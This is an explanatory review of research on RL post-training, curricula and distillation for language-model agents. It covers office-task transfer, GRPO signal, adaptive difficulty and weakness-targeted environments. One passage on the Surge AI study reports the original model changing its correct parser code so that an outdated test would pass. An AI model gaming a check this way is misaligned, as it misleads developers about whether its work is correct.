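*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks in 27 categories, with no coding tasks. A typical task might require the agent to review a firm's software subscriptions, using contracts, spreadsheets and usage reports, and recommend which to cancel. After training, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, the harder set of software issues, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

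The benchmark has 731 issues, so this 5.8-point gain is a net 42 issues. The trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Chance would rarely produce a split this uneven, so the improvement is probably real for this pair of models. There was only one training run, so it is unknown whether a second would repeat the improvement.

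The records of the attempts suggest that training changed how the model worked. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112, and the model spent less effort rereading. In one case, both versions wrote a text parser that correctly preserved certain line endings, but an old test required the parser to remove them. The original model changed its correct code to pass the test, whereas the trained model correctly identified the test as out of date. Surge AI's own account compares this to an engineer who reviews code better after a year of planning weddings. However, the detailed case studies cover only issues that the trained model newly solved, so they cannot explain the 35 or so that only the original model solved.

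RL may not account for all of the improvement. The original model rarely got far enough in an office task to earn a reward, so Ritchie and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,000 successful trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6. Some of the new habits could be copied from Kimi K2.6, and the experiment has no version with fine-tuning alone to check this. It also has no version trained on an equal budget of coding tasks or ordinary text, so it cannot show that office work was a good way to gain those 5.8 points.

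The independent studies by Xi and by Liu tested transfer between unlike tasks, with much less encouraging results. But they used models less than a tenth as large as Surge's and trained them in only one or two simple environments, so they don't replicate the Surge experiment. No outside group appears to have tested transfer from office work to software.

### What could reconcile the results

Model size is the most obvious difference and the hardest to assess. A large model has learned a great deal about software that it fails to use, so better working habits could raise its coding score without any new knowledge. A 3B model has learned less. Yet within the individual studies, size has no consistent effect. Xi's 3B and 7B models gained almost equally in environments they hadn't trained in, at 3.3 and 3.4 points. In the harness experiment, variety raised the average score of the 4B model by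 9.2 points and that of the 30B model by 5.5 when they were trained with GRPO. With PPO, another RL algorithm, the gains were 3.0 and 5.6 points. The difference between 7 and 122 billion parameters might still matter, but nobody has tested it with the same practice tasks.

Whether skills carry over may depend more on what the model learned in pretraining than on its size. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, and attributes this to how common these subjects are in pretraining data. It finds minimal benefit for abstract logic, which is sparse in that data. If this is right, broad web data determines how far skills learned in targeted practice carry over, and the two kinds of data complement each other more than they compete.

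The number of environments is the better-supported explanation. When an agent practises only in BabyAI, relying on the list of actions works every time, so GRPO always reinforces it. In a collection of 27 kinds of office task, a trick that suits one spreadsheet tool earns reward on a small share of attempts, while reading the instructions properly earns it on nearly all of them. This would explain why a second environment added so little in Xi's experiment and 256 added so much in Zeng's. Similarity between interfaces accounts for much of the remaining variation, including the easy transfer from SearchQA to WebShop.

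For an agent to learn to check its work, the tasks must reward checking as well as be varied. In BabyAI, training cut the 3B model's average attempt from 10.8 turns to 4.2, which is efficient in a small grid with a plain goal. Across the five environments, Xi and colleagues found that more than 10% of the trained agents' failures came from settling on an answer without verifying it. Surge AI's tasks hide the grader and have many requirements, so an agent that skips a check often loses reward. Both sets of agents learned what their environments rewarded, but only the habit of checking is useful in a code repository.

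## Does it pay to choose and order the practice tasks?

A developer with a varied set of practice environments still has to decide which tasks the model should attempt, and when. Researchers use the word "curriculum" both for putting easy tasks before hard ones and for building tasks around a particular model's weaknesses, such as cancelling a booking without checking the rules. In RL, it clearly helps to avoid tasks that the model always or never completes. The evidence that a fixed easy-to-hard order beats a shuffled mixture is much weaker. Building tasks around weaknesses did well in a small test, but the test did not show why.

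### From simple shapes to language models

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the idea in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), comparing it to schooling and to the gradual training of animals. They traced it to a 1993 study by Elman, in which a network learned a simple grammar by starting small, but noted that Rohde and Plaut had seriously questioned Elman's conclusions in 1999.

Their definition gives each training example z a weight W(z) between 0 and 1 that changes over training. If P(z) is the example's share of the full training data, its share at stage λ is

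Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z)

where λ runs from 0 to 1. The sequence is a curriculum if no weight ever falls, the mixture becomes steadily more varied, and every weight ends at 1. The model therefore keeps seeing the easy examples after the hard ones arrive. Many later methods drop the easy examples, so they are curricula only in a looser sense.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained networks to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Networks that first saw only squares, circles and equilateral triangles made fewer errors on the full range of shapes. They did best when they spent half of the maximum training time on the simple shapes. The networks that started with simple shapes had seen more examples in total, so the researchers also trained one on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse.

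The benefit was hard to reproduce in ordinary supervised training. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers. They tried 180 schedules for adding examples and tested each with easy examples first, hard examples first, and a random order. With normal training time, none did significantly better than plain shuffling. Putting easy examples first helped when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or fewer, or when some labels were wrong.

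Web pretraining is somewhat like both exceptions, because the text is noisy and models train on much of it only once or a few times. Results on ordering web text are mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that models did better when trained on text in order of difficulty than on the same text shuffled. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 410 million parameters, order helped some grammatical skills and harmed others. One ordering raised scores on one type of question by about 9 points on average, though it didn't help the largest model. Another lowered scores on superlatives by about 14 points.

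### Why difficulty matters more in RL

In supervised training, even a very hard example comes with its answer, so the model can learn something from it. In GRPO, a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail teaches it nothing. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of p per attempt, the chance that a group of eight has mixed results is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with mixed results |
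|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that in about 44% of groups of eight logged attempts, all eight received the same reward.

Long tasks make this problem worse. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot repair errors. On a 10-step task, 97% of its groups would have mixed results. This would fall to 29% on a 30-step task and 1.4% on a 60-step task. The agent would therefore have almost nothing to learn from at 60 steps, even though it is just as skilled at each step as on the shorter tasks.

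Increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 64 gives a mixed group 47% of the time on a task with a 1% success rate, but takes eight times the compute. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. *Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared the two algorithms on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, allowing the same total number of attempts. DAPO scored lower than GRPO with models of 1.7 billion parameters (19.7% against 22.3%) and 4 billion (42.0% against 54.3%), but higher with 8 billion (58.7% against 52.0%). Replacing discarded groups also uses attempts, so it is more efficient to choose tasks that are less likely to produce such groups.

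### Easy tasks first, or everything mixed?

The simplest way to order practice tasks is to put easy ones first, in the hope that the model can solve the hard ones by the time it reaches them. Xi and colleagues tested this in the same five text environments they used to measure transfer. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard halves by how often the 7B model solved them before training. They then trained models on the easy half first, the hard half first, or both mixed together.

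| Model and order | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mixture | 87.9 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 91.8 | 86.6 |
| 3B, easy then hard | 88.7 | 38.5 | 76.3 | 94.4 | 89.3 |
| 3B, hard then easy | 85.7 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 93.6 | 88.6 |
| 7B, mixture | 86.5 | 46.1 | 80.9 | – | 88.8 |
| 7B, easy then hard | 83.0 | 44.8 | 83.8 | 93.6 | 90.2 |
| 7B, hard then easy | 83.3 | 42.3 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 86.5 |

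The table leaves out one result, the 7B mixture's ALFWorld score, because the published overall score (92.0) is lower than the scores for both the easy tasks (97.7) and the hard tasks (97.2), which is impossible.

Easy-to-hard training beat the mixture in six of the nine remaining comparisons, but its average advantage across all nine was only half a point. For the 7B model, it helped in TextCraft and BabyAI and hurt in WebShop and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues conclude that a curriculum further improves performance, but differences this small and inconsistent could come from chance. The evidence against the reverse order is stronger, since starting with the easy tasks beat starting with the hard ones in nine of ten comparisons, by about 2 points on average.

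The gains also don't closely match what the arithmetic of mixed groups predicts. The untrained 3B model solved hard TextCraft tasks in only 2.3% of attempts, so starting with easy tasks should have helped, and it did. Easy-to-hard training raised the model's score on those hard tasks to 52.9%, compared with 47.4% for the mixture. But the untrained model had also solved only 6.5% of hard SearchQA questions, and there the mixture did better, scoring 22.1% compared with 19.8% for easy-to-hard training.

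The order of whole environments can matter too. An agent that practised in BabyAI and then SearchQA outscored one that took them in the opposite order by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10 points in ALFWorld. Neither agent had practised in those two environments. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first environment. But when they trained a model in all five environments in turn, the order made little difference to its final scores.

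A more controlled study, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* by Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), found no reliable benefit from ordering the tasks. They trained six models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. They compared shuffled problems with several orders, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy, using the same number of training updates each time. No order gave consistently better results than shuffling with either supervised fine-tuning or RL, even on problems harder than those in training.

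One of their results suggests why shuffling works so well. Before RL, Llama 3.2 1B solved only 4% of one type of word problem with ten quantities. After RL on problems with two to ten quantities, it solved 94% of the ten-quantity problems, whether the training problems came in order or shuffled. A shuffled mixture contains easy problems from the start. As the model learns from these, it begins to solve harder ones, which then produce mixed groups too, so it moves from easy to hard without anyone ordering the problems. A deliberate order might still reach the same score sooner, but we can't tell from the final results.

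This will happen only if the mixture includes enough tasks within the model's reach and skill at easy tasks carries over to hard ones. A developer whose tasks are nearly all too hard needs to change the tasks as well as their order.

### Adjusting difficulty as the model improves

Zeng and colleagues gave each of their 400 puzzle environments an adjustable difficulty level, such as the length of a list to sort. Practice begins at level 0. When the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the current highest level, the program adds the next level. It drops the lowest levels once the range becomes too wide.

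The researchers compared this with fixed ranges of difficulty for sorting and for multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the model eventually mastered all the problems, so the share that gave mixed results fell to zero. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, some problems remained useful throughout, but far fewer than with adaptive difficulty. Adaptive difficulty matched or beat the fixed range of 0 to 20 on a test that used nearly the same levels as that range, which should have favoured the fixed range.

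Setting difficulty by hand becomes impractical with many environments. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 at once with adaptive difficulty, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave consistently worse results than adaptive difficulty in environments the models had not practised in. A narrower range might have done better, because more than a third of this one lay above any level the adaptive runs reached. But a developer could not have known the right range for each environment before training.

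This is good evidence for adapting difficulty on puzzles that a model answers in one reply. Most agent tasks, such as fixing a software bug, have no difficulty setting to adjust, so researchers have looked for other ways to make a task easier without replacing it.

### Starting near the end of the task

One way is to start the model partway through a task. In the calendar example from the first section, a program could replay the first part of a successful attempt, including the search for the right file and the test that triggers the crash. The model would then only have to edit the function and check the result. Once it usually succeeded from there, training would move the starting point earlier, until the model did the whole task. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. It traces the idea to robot control, where researchers restarted practice from states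 close to the goal.

Kim and colleagues tested several versions on BFCL, with 16 attempts per group. In the simplest version, the starting point could fall only between a user's requests. It moved earlier if at least 12 attempts in a group succeeded and later if no more than one did. Other versions also allowed a start between any two tool calls, and chose the position either at random or by using past results to favour positions likely to produce both successes and failures. In all the tests, the model had to do the whole task without help.

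| Training method | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 22.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Movable start, initially at the beginning | 22.0% | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Movable start, initially near the end | 24.3% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Any tool call, chosen at random | 29.0% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| Any tool call, chosen from past results | 30.0% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

Starting practice near the end of a task worked better than starting at the beginning at every model size. Early in training, the 8B model failed every attempt in 43% of its groups of attempts under ordinary GRPO, compared with 26% when practice started near the end. Replaying the earlier steps also saved computing time, because the model had less to write.

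Smaller steps between starting points did not help on their own. When Kim and colleagues kept the simple rule for moving the start but let it fall between any two tool calls, scores dropped slightly at all three model sizes. Choosing starting points from past results gave the best scores, including on three kinds of task left out of training, where it beat GRPO by 2.4 to 4.1 points. But random starting points alone produced much of the improvement, especially in the smallest model. Practising from many different points may itself help, because it gives the model experience of late steps it would otherwise seldom reach.

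The method also worked in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. It raised the success rate from 43.1% to 47.2% on the normal test and from 20.9% to 22.3% on the harder one, and it used about 21% less computing time for training.

Every guided run used successful trajectories, which ordinary GRPO did not have. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning on the same trajectories before ordinary RL, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. They also repeated the tests but not the training, so differences of a few points could be due to luck in a single training run.

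*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) applies the same principle to hard reasoning problems that a model practically never solves, which it calls the "dead zone". The method shows the model the beginning of a known solution and adjusts how much it shows until the model sometimes finishes correctly. This makes many of these problems usable for practice, but it too needs existing solutions.

### Making tasks longer in stages

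If nobody has solved the long tasks, a developer can make other long tasks by joining short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joins school arithmetic problems into chains. In one chain, the first problem is to find what a babysitter earned in 50 minutes. That answer sets the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third. The model earns a reward only if the last answer is right.

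The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 steps at each length. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on new chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on new chains of five. Training only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a shuffled mixture of all lengths brought no improvement on long chains. Because the mixture used as much computing as the staged training, the comparison between them is the strongest evidence here for ordering tasks deliberately.

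Motwani and colleagues explain the result by the number of attempts a model needs before it earns a reward. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time would need 1,024 attempts, on average, to succeed once. If it had already mastered the first nine steps on shorter tasks, it would need only two. They prove that, under their assumptions, staged training makes the amount of practice needed grow polynomially with task length instead of exponentially.

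Rare rewards may not be the whole explanation. If all chains of five were equally hard, a model that solves 3.6% of them would get both successes and failures in about a quarter of its groups of eight attempts. After training on chains of up to four, its success rate on chains of five was 9.2%, which would raise the share of mixed groups to 54%. That is a clear advantage for staged training, but a quarter of groups should have been enough for the model trained without stages to learn something. Each reward also covers five calculations, so it gives the model little information about which of them went wrong.

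It is also unclear why a shuffled mixture failed here but succeeded for Mordig and colleagues. The tasks may differ in how easily skills carry over. Adding ten quantities takes much the same method as adding four, whereas a chain requires the model to keep track of intermediate answers while solving a different problem at each link. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of pairs, about half the rate expected if errors on the two problems were independent. Practice on single problems does little to teach the skill of chaining them, which is consistent with the experiments in artificial worlds.

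For agents, researchers more often keep the same tasks and gradually raise the number of turns the agent may take. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), agents that could take many turns from the start tended to repeat themselves and act without purpose, and training often collapsed. Raising the limit in phases avoided this. In web-task experiments in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), agents trained with a low limit often stopped too early in tests, even when they had more turns available. Agents trained with 20 turns learned slowly, because it was harder to tell which of their many actions had led to the reward. For similar reasons, *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose limit grew to 75 turns during training.

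A turn limit also restricts which tasks an agent can learn from. If an agent may take only ten turns, every attempt at a task that needs eleven will fail, and the agent will learn nothing from that task under GRPO. Early practice is therefore limited to short tasks, even when the training set includes long ones.

Most of these schedules raise the limit at fixed times, whether or not the agent is ready. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, instead set the limit from the agent's own successes. Their program finds the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished, adds a small margin, and moves the limit part of the way towards the result:

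new limit = (1 − α) · old limit + α · (90th percentile + margin)

Suppose the limit is 30 turns, 90% of successes take no more than 16, and the margin is 4. With α = 0.1, the next limit is 29, and it will keep falling towards 20 unless the agent begins to succeed on longer tasks. On AppWorld and BFCL, success rates stopped rising once agents had enough turns, but raising the limit further still increased the compute used in training. The adjustable limit gave the best success rates with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on AppWorld.

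This approach is risky for a developer who wants agents to take on longer work. The program learns only from successes, and most early successes come from short tasks, so it could settle on a limit that suits those tasks but stops the agent from ever finishing long ones. The margin reduces this risk, but only for tasks slightly longer than those the agent already completes.

### Building practice around a model's weaknesses

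All of these methods choose tasks by difficulty, without considering why the model fails. For example, an agent might complete a third of its customer service tasks and fail the rest because it seldom checks the refund policy. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward would not reveal that cause.

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step system that looks for such causes and builds an environment to address each one. The Stanford group presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

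First, the untrained agent attempts tasks in the target environment, and a language model compares its successes with its failures. The model makes a fixed list of capabilities and labels each one in every attempt as present, lacking or unnecessary. Suppose checking the policy was necessary in 40 failed attempts and lacking in 20 of them, and necessary in 50 successful attempts and lacking in 5. The capability was then lacking in 50% of the failures that needed it and 10% of such successes, a difference of 40 percentage points. TRACE keeps a capability if this difference is at least 20 points and the capability was lacking in at least 10% of all failures. Comparing the two groups helps to exclude common faults that don't affect the outcome.

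On the airline and shop tasks of τ²-Bench, this process picked out four weaknesses:

- misreading structured records, such as taking the price of the wrong cabin class;
- stopping after the first part of a request with several parts;
- acting without checking whether the rules allow it;
- calling the right tool with the wrong details.

The researchers repeated the analysis ten times. It found the first three weaknesses every time and the last one eight times.

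Second, a language model writes a practice environment for each weakness. The environment keeps the target's tools and rules but generates its own customers, records and requests, and a program checks the outcome. In the structured-records environment, an agent that makes the correct change to the database but tells the customer the wrong thing gets a reward of 0.3 instead of 1. The language model is told to write tasks that the untrained agent completes about 30% to 60% of the time. With pass-or-fail rewards, at least 94% of groups of eight attempts at such a task would include both successes and failures.

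Third, RL trains a separate adapter in each environment. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here equal to 5.3% of the model's parameters, that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Finally, for each new task, the original model reads the request and descriptions of the four capabilities and picks one adapter or none.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave every training method the same total number of steps, except the single adapter, which had about a quarter as many. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

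| Method | τ²-Bench tasks solved, of 164 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54 (33%) |
| Fine-tuning on varied public agent trajectories | 53 (32%) |
| RL in the target environment | 62 (38%) |
| RL in untargeted synthetic environments | 63 (38%) |
| Weaknesses described in an optimised prompt | 65 (40%) |
| RL for one weakness, best single adapter | 66 (40%) |
| RL for all four weaknesses, one shared adapter | 67 (41%) |
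| TRACE, with four adapters | 77 (47%) |

TRACE solved 15 more tasks than RL in the target environment and 14 more than RL in untargeted environments. It kept improving until the end of training, while RL in the target environment levelled off. On ToolSandBox, a 129-task test of tool use, TRACE completed 26 tasks perfectly, compared with 22 for RL in the target environment, 20 for RL in untargeted environments, and 19 for the untrained model.

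However, most of the advantage on τ²-Bench came from keeping the four skills in separate adapters and choosing between them, which added 10 solved tasks. With all four targeted environments and a single adapter, the model solved 67 tasks, only 4 or 5 more than with the alternatives, which could easily be chance. The untargeted methods did not use separate adapters, so a fairer comparison would train four adapters in untargeted environments and choose between them in the same way.

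The single adapter is better evidence for targeting, because it solved 66 tasks with a quarter of the training. But it was the best of several, so its score is somewhat higher than a typical one. Its environment was also designed to be suitably difficult. It may have needed less training partly because fewer groups were wasted, and an untargeted environment with the same success rate might provide some of that benefit too.

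The diagnosis used failures on the same benchmark later used to measure the improvement. This suits a company that wants its agent to do better in one known environment, and RL in the target environment had the same access. But the improvement does not show that the repaired skills would help elsewhere. To test that, researchers could diagnose weaknesses on airline tasks and measure the improvement on an unfamiliar system, such as a bank's.

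TRACE could also be less effective on longer tasks because it chooses one adapter at the start and uses it throughout. A customer who wants to cancel two bookings and change a third, for example, may need an agent that checks the rules, reads the records correctly and finishes every part of the request. One adapter trained on all four skills might suit such a task better, but in this experiment the shared adapter solved only 13 more tasks than the untrained model, while TRACE solved 23 more.

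## How much can a model learn by copying a stronger one?

Some of the results described so far depended on another model's outputs. Cai and colleagues needed a teacher model's worked solutions to widen the range of problems a model could solve, and Ritchie and colleagues fine-tuned their model on another model's office work before RL. Researchers call this distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs or token probabilities of another (the teacher). Distillation can give a student much of its teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute that RL would need. It seldom takes the student far beyond the teacher, and it can damage the student's skills when the two models have learned different ways of doing the same job.

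### Copying finished attempts

In the simplest form, the teacher attempts tasks, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the useful trajectories. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), the technology company Kuaishou used this method on a small model. Stronger models attempted about 12,000 software problems, and the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on data that included about 66,000 examples from these attempts. The resulting model scored 38.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.0% for Qwen's own general-purpose version of the same base. RL on software tasks then raised the score only to 40.4%.

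The team discarded attempts that never produced a patch. Also discarding attempts whose patch failed the tests made almost no difference. A failed attempt at a real bug can still contain dozens of sensible searches and edits. Flawed demonstrations did severe harm in the crafting game, where they contained nothing worth copying.

When the team fine-tuned a different student model on the same data, almost all of its scores fell to zero. This student had already learned to reason at length, and it wrote such long thoughts before each tool call that it reached its output limit before finishing.

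Copying also leaves a gap that grows with the length of the task. Suppose the teacher in the calendar example always opens the right file first. Its trajectories then never show what to do after opening the wrong one. A student that makes this mistake is in a situation it has not seen in training, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. The standard name for this problem is exposure bias (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

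### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation reduces this gap by letting the student act. The teacher only reads the student's attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing games and learning only who won, copying trajectories is like watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move the learner makes.

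Training reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, giving most weight to what the student tends to write. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the divergence at one position is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum covers every possible token. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and training tries to lower its total over all the tokens in an attempt.

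Suppose two tests have just failed, and the next token can only be "submit" or "read". The student gives "submit" a probability of 80% and "read" 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36.

A version that needs less compute scores only the token the student wrote, using ln(q/p). "Submit" scores −2.08, so training makes it less likely, whereas "read" would have scored +1.50. If the student then writes "patch", and both models give "patch" a 95% chance after "submit", that token scores zero, so only the bad decision is penalised. Thinking Machines Lab saw this in a real attempt, where the score penalised the tokens that led the student to a wrong final answer but not the answer itself, which was predictable by then.

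The reverse divergence penalises a student heavily for doing what the teacher would not do, and only lightly for ignoring some of what the teacher would do. If the teacher uses two good fixes equally often and the student uses only one of them, the divergence is 0.69, but if the student uses both and the teacher would never use one of them, it is infinite. Fine-tuning on the teacher's trajectories minimises the divergence in the other direction, so these penalties are swapped.

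### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail score gives a model very little information about a long attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares the most a model could learn from RL and from pretraining. Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can already guess much of the text, so each token supplies perhaps 3 bits. A pass-or-fail attempt supplies at most one bit, however long it is. For reasoning problems that take more than 10,000 tokens, that is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a hard agent task takes about a million tokens.

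Even one bit is the best case, which requires a success rate of 50%. At a success rate of s, the average information is

H(s) = −s · log₂(s) − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)

This gives 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

Thinking Machines Lab extends Ord's argument to teachers, stating that the information from distillation grows with the number of tokens in the attempt. This is also an upper limit, because many tokens are as predictable as "patch" and teach the student nothing. *ToolOPD* (2026) observes that a few critical tool decisions typically determine the outcome of a long task. But feedback on those few decisions provides much more information than one verdict on the whole attempt.

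Thinking Machines Lab compared RL with distillation by training Qwen3-8B-Base in mathematics with RL, then using the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. RL took 70 training steps. The copy reached the same level in fewer than 10, with 50 to 100 times less compute. The comparison is unusually clean because both runs started from the same model and aimed for the same final behaviour. In another test, the student trained on a single mathematics problem and roughly matched its teacher after 5,120 scored attempts, so distillation can also work with very few practice tasks.

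The Qwen team had reported a similar advantage. RL raised a student's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using about 1,800. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, including any RL, and the student answered each problem in a single reply.

### Fewer bits, better aimed

Ord concedes that the amount of information is not the same as its value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post marked as speculative, develops this point into a fuller reply. It argues that a web-trained model that sometimes succeeds needs only a small change to succeed reliably. RL supplies few bits, but they all concern the task,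 so it can make a small, precise change that leaves most other skills alone. Learning a language from scratch would take far more bits than RL can supply.

The experiments support the claim about other skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, when both had reached similar performance on a new task. How much a model forgot depended on how far its behaviour on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than RL. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that RL changed only a small part of a model's weights across seven algorithms and ten models.

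However, the earlier skills may survive because the model trains on its own attempts, rather than because the reward is sparse. Shenfeld and colleagues give this explanation, and on-policy distillation also trains the model on its own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab has used on-policy distillation to recover forgotten skills. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, raised that score to 83%, while the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. Forgetting is therefore a much weaker argument against on-policy distillation than against copying finished trajectories.

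Feedback on every token may reward the wrong things. Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, studied models that act as their own teachers with the help of extra information. Tool use collapsed in some set-ups, probably because matching a teacher reinforces both useful skills and shortcuts, regardless of which actions earned the reward. Their remedy uses the task reward to determine which attempts to reinforce, and uses the teacher only to adjust how much each token counts.

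Long attempts add to the risk. *TurnOPD* (2026) cites diagnostic studies in which dense supervision of long trajectories was unreliable. After a weak student has made mistakes for thirty turns, the teacher may be scoring a situation that it would never have reached itself and cannot recover from.

### Demonstrations first, then practice

A developer can also combine the two sources by first copying a teacher and then switching to RL. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) examines when to switch. The teacher was Llama 3.3 70B and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. The student practised on MiniWoB++, a set of 30 small web tasks that take 2 to 5 steps, and on WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks that take 3 to 10 steps. The researchers tried 1,370 training configurations. The table gives success rates on new versions of the training tasks and on tasks left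 out of training.

| Model | MiniWoB++, familiar tasks | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, familiar tasks | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, untrained | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Student, RL only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Student, demonstrations only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Student, demonstrations then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

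The combination of imitation and RL scored highest among the students on all four tests. To find the best time to switch, the researchers saved copies of the student at regular intervals during imitation and started RL from each. Switching early, but not immediately, worked best. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, imitation alone needed about 11 exaFLOPs of compute to reach its peak (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). An early switch to RL reached the same level with about 6, or some 45% less. The count includes the compute used for the teacher's failed attempts, which the researchers discarded.

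This may be because RL learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. RL alone achieved nothing on familiar WorkArena tasks, but after some demonstrations the student probably succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts, which take less compute than more demonstrations from a model nine times its size. A curriculum that favoured half-mastered tasks helped when RL began with the untrained student, but hurt after the student had learned from the teacher's demonstrations.

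The benefit of adding RL after training on demonstrations is least certain on new tasks, where it would matter most. On new WorkArena tasks, RL raised the score by 2.4 points over demonstrations alone, but each score had a standard error of 2.0 points. These tasks are also short compared with real software work.

### When the teacher beat the reward

Men and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with GRPO in their crafting game. The students were the three models they had trained on different shares of flawed demonstrations, and each then practised on middle-length tasks from one of the three domains. The teacher had the same knowledge of recipes and solved every task. The table gives results averaged over all domains and task lengths.

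| Earlier demonstrations | Score | Before | After distillation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Average per attempt | 79.3% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| | Solved at least once in 8 | 82.3% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Half flawed | Average per attempt | 26.1% | 41.4% | 39.6% |
| | Solved at least once in 8 | 44.0% | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| Two-thirds flawed | Average per attempt | 15.2% | 34.1% | 14.9% |
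| | Solved at least once in 8 | 22.3% | 38.9% | 21.9% |

Distillation's advantage over GRPO was clearest with the weakest student. That student almost never completed a middle-length task, so GRPO had almost no successes to reinforce, while the teacher could still score every token. Training the same student on short tasks raised GRPO's average to 22.6%, but distillation on short tasks reached 33.6%.

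With the half-flawed student, distillation did slightly better on a single attempt, but GRPO solved many more tasks at least once in eight attempts. This fits the uneven penalties of reverse KL, which push a student towards one of the teacher's habits and let it drop the others. A developer who plans further RL might prefer the GRPO student, because its more varied attempts give RL more successes to reinforce.

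### When the teacher knew another way

In another experiment, Men and colleagues gave the half-flawed student a teacher that was also perfect at its own recipes but made the same products from different ingredients. In one of their illustrations, one procedure makes wool from water, grass seed and a lamb, and the other uses water, cotton seed and spinning.

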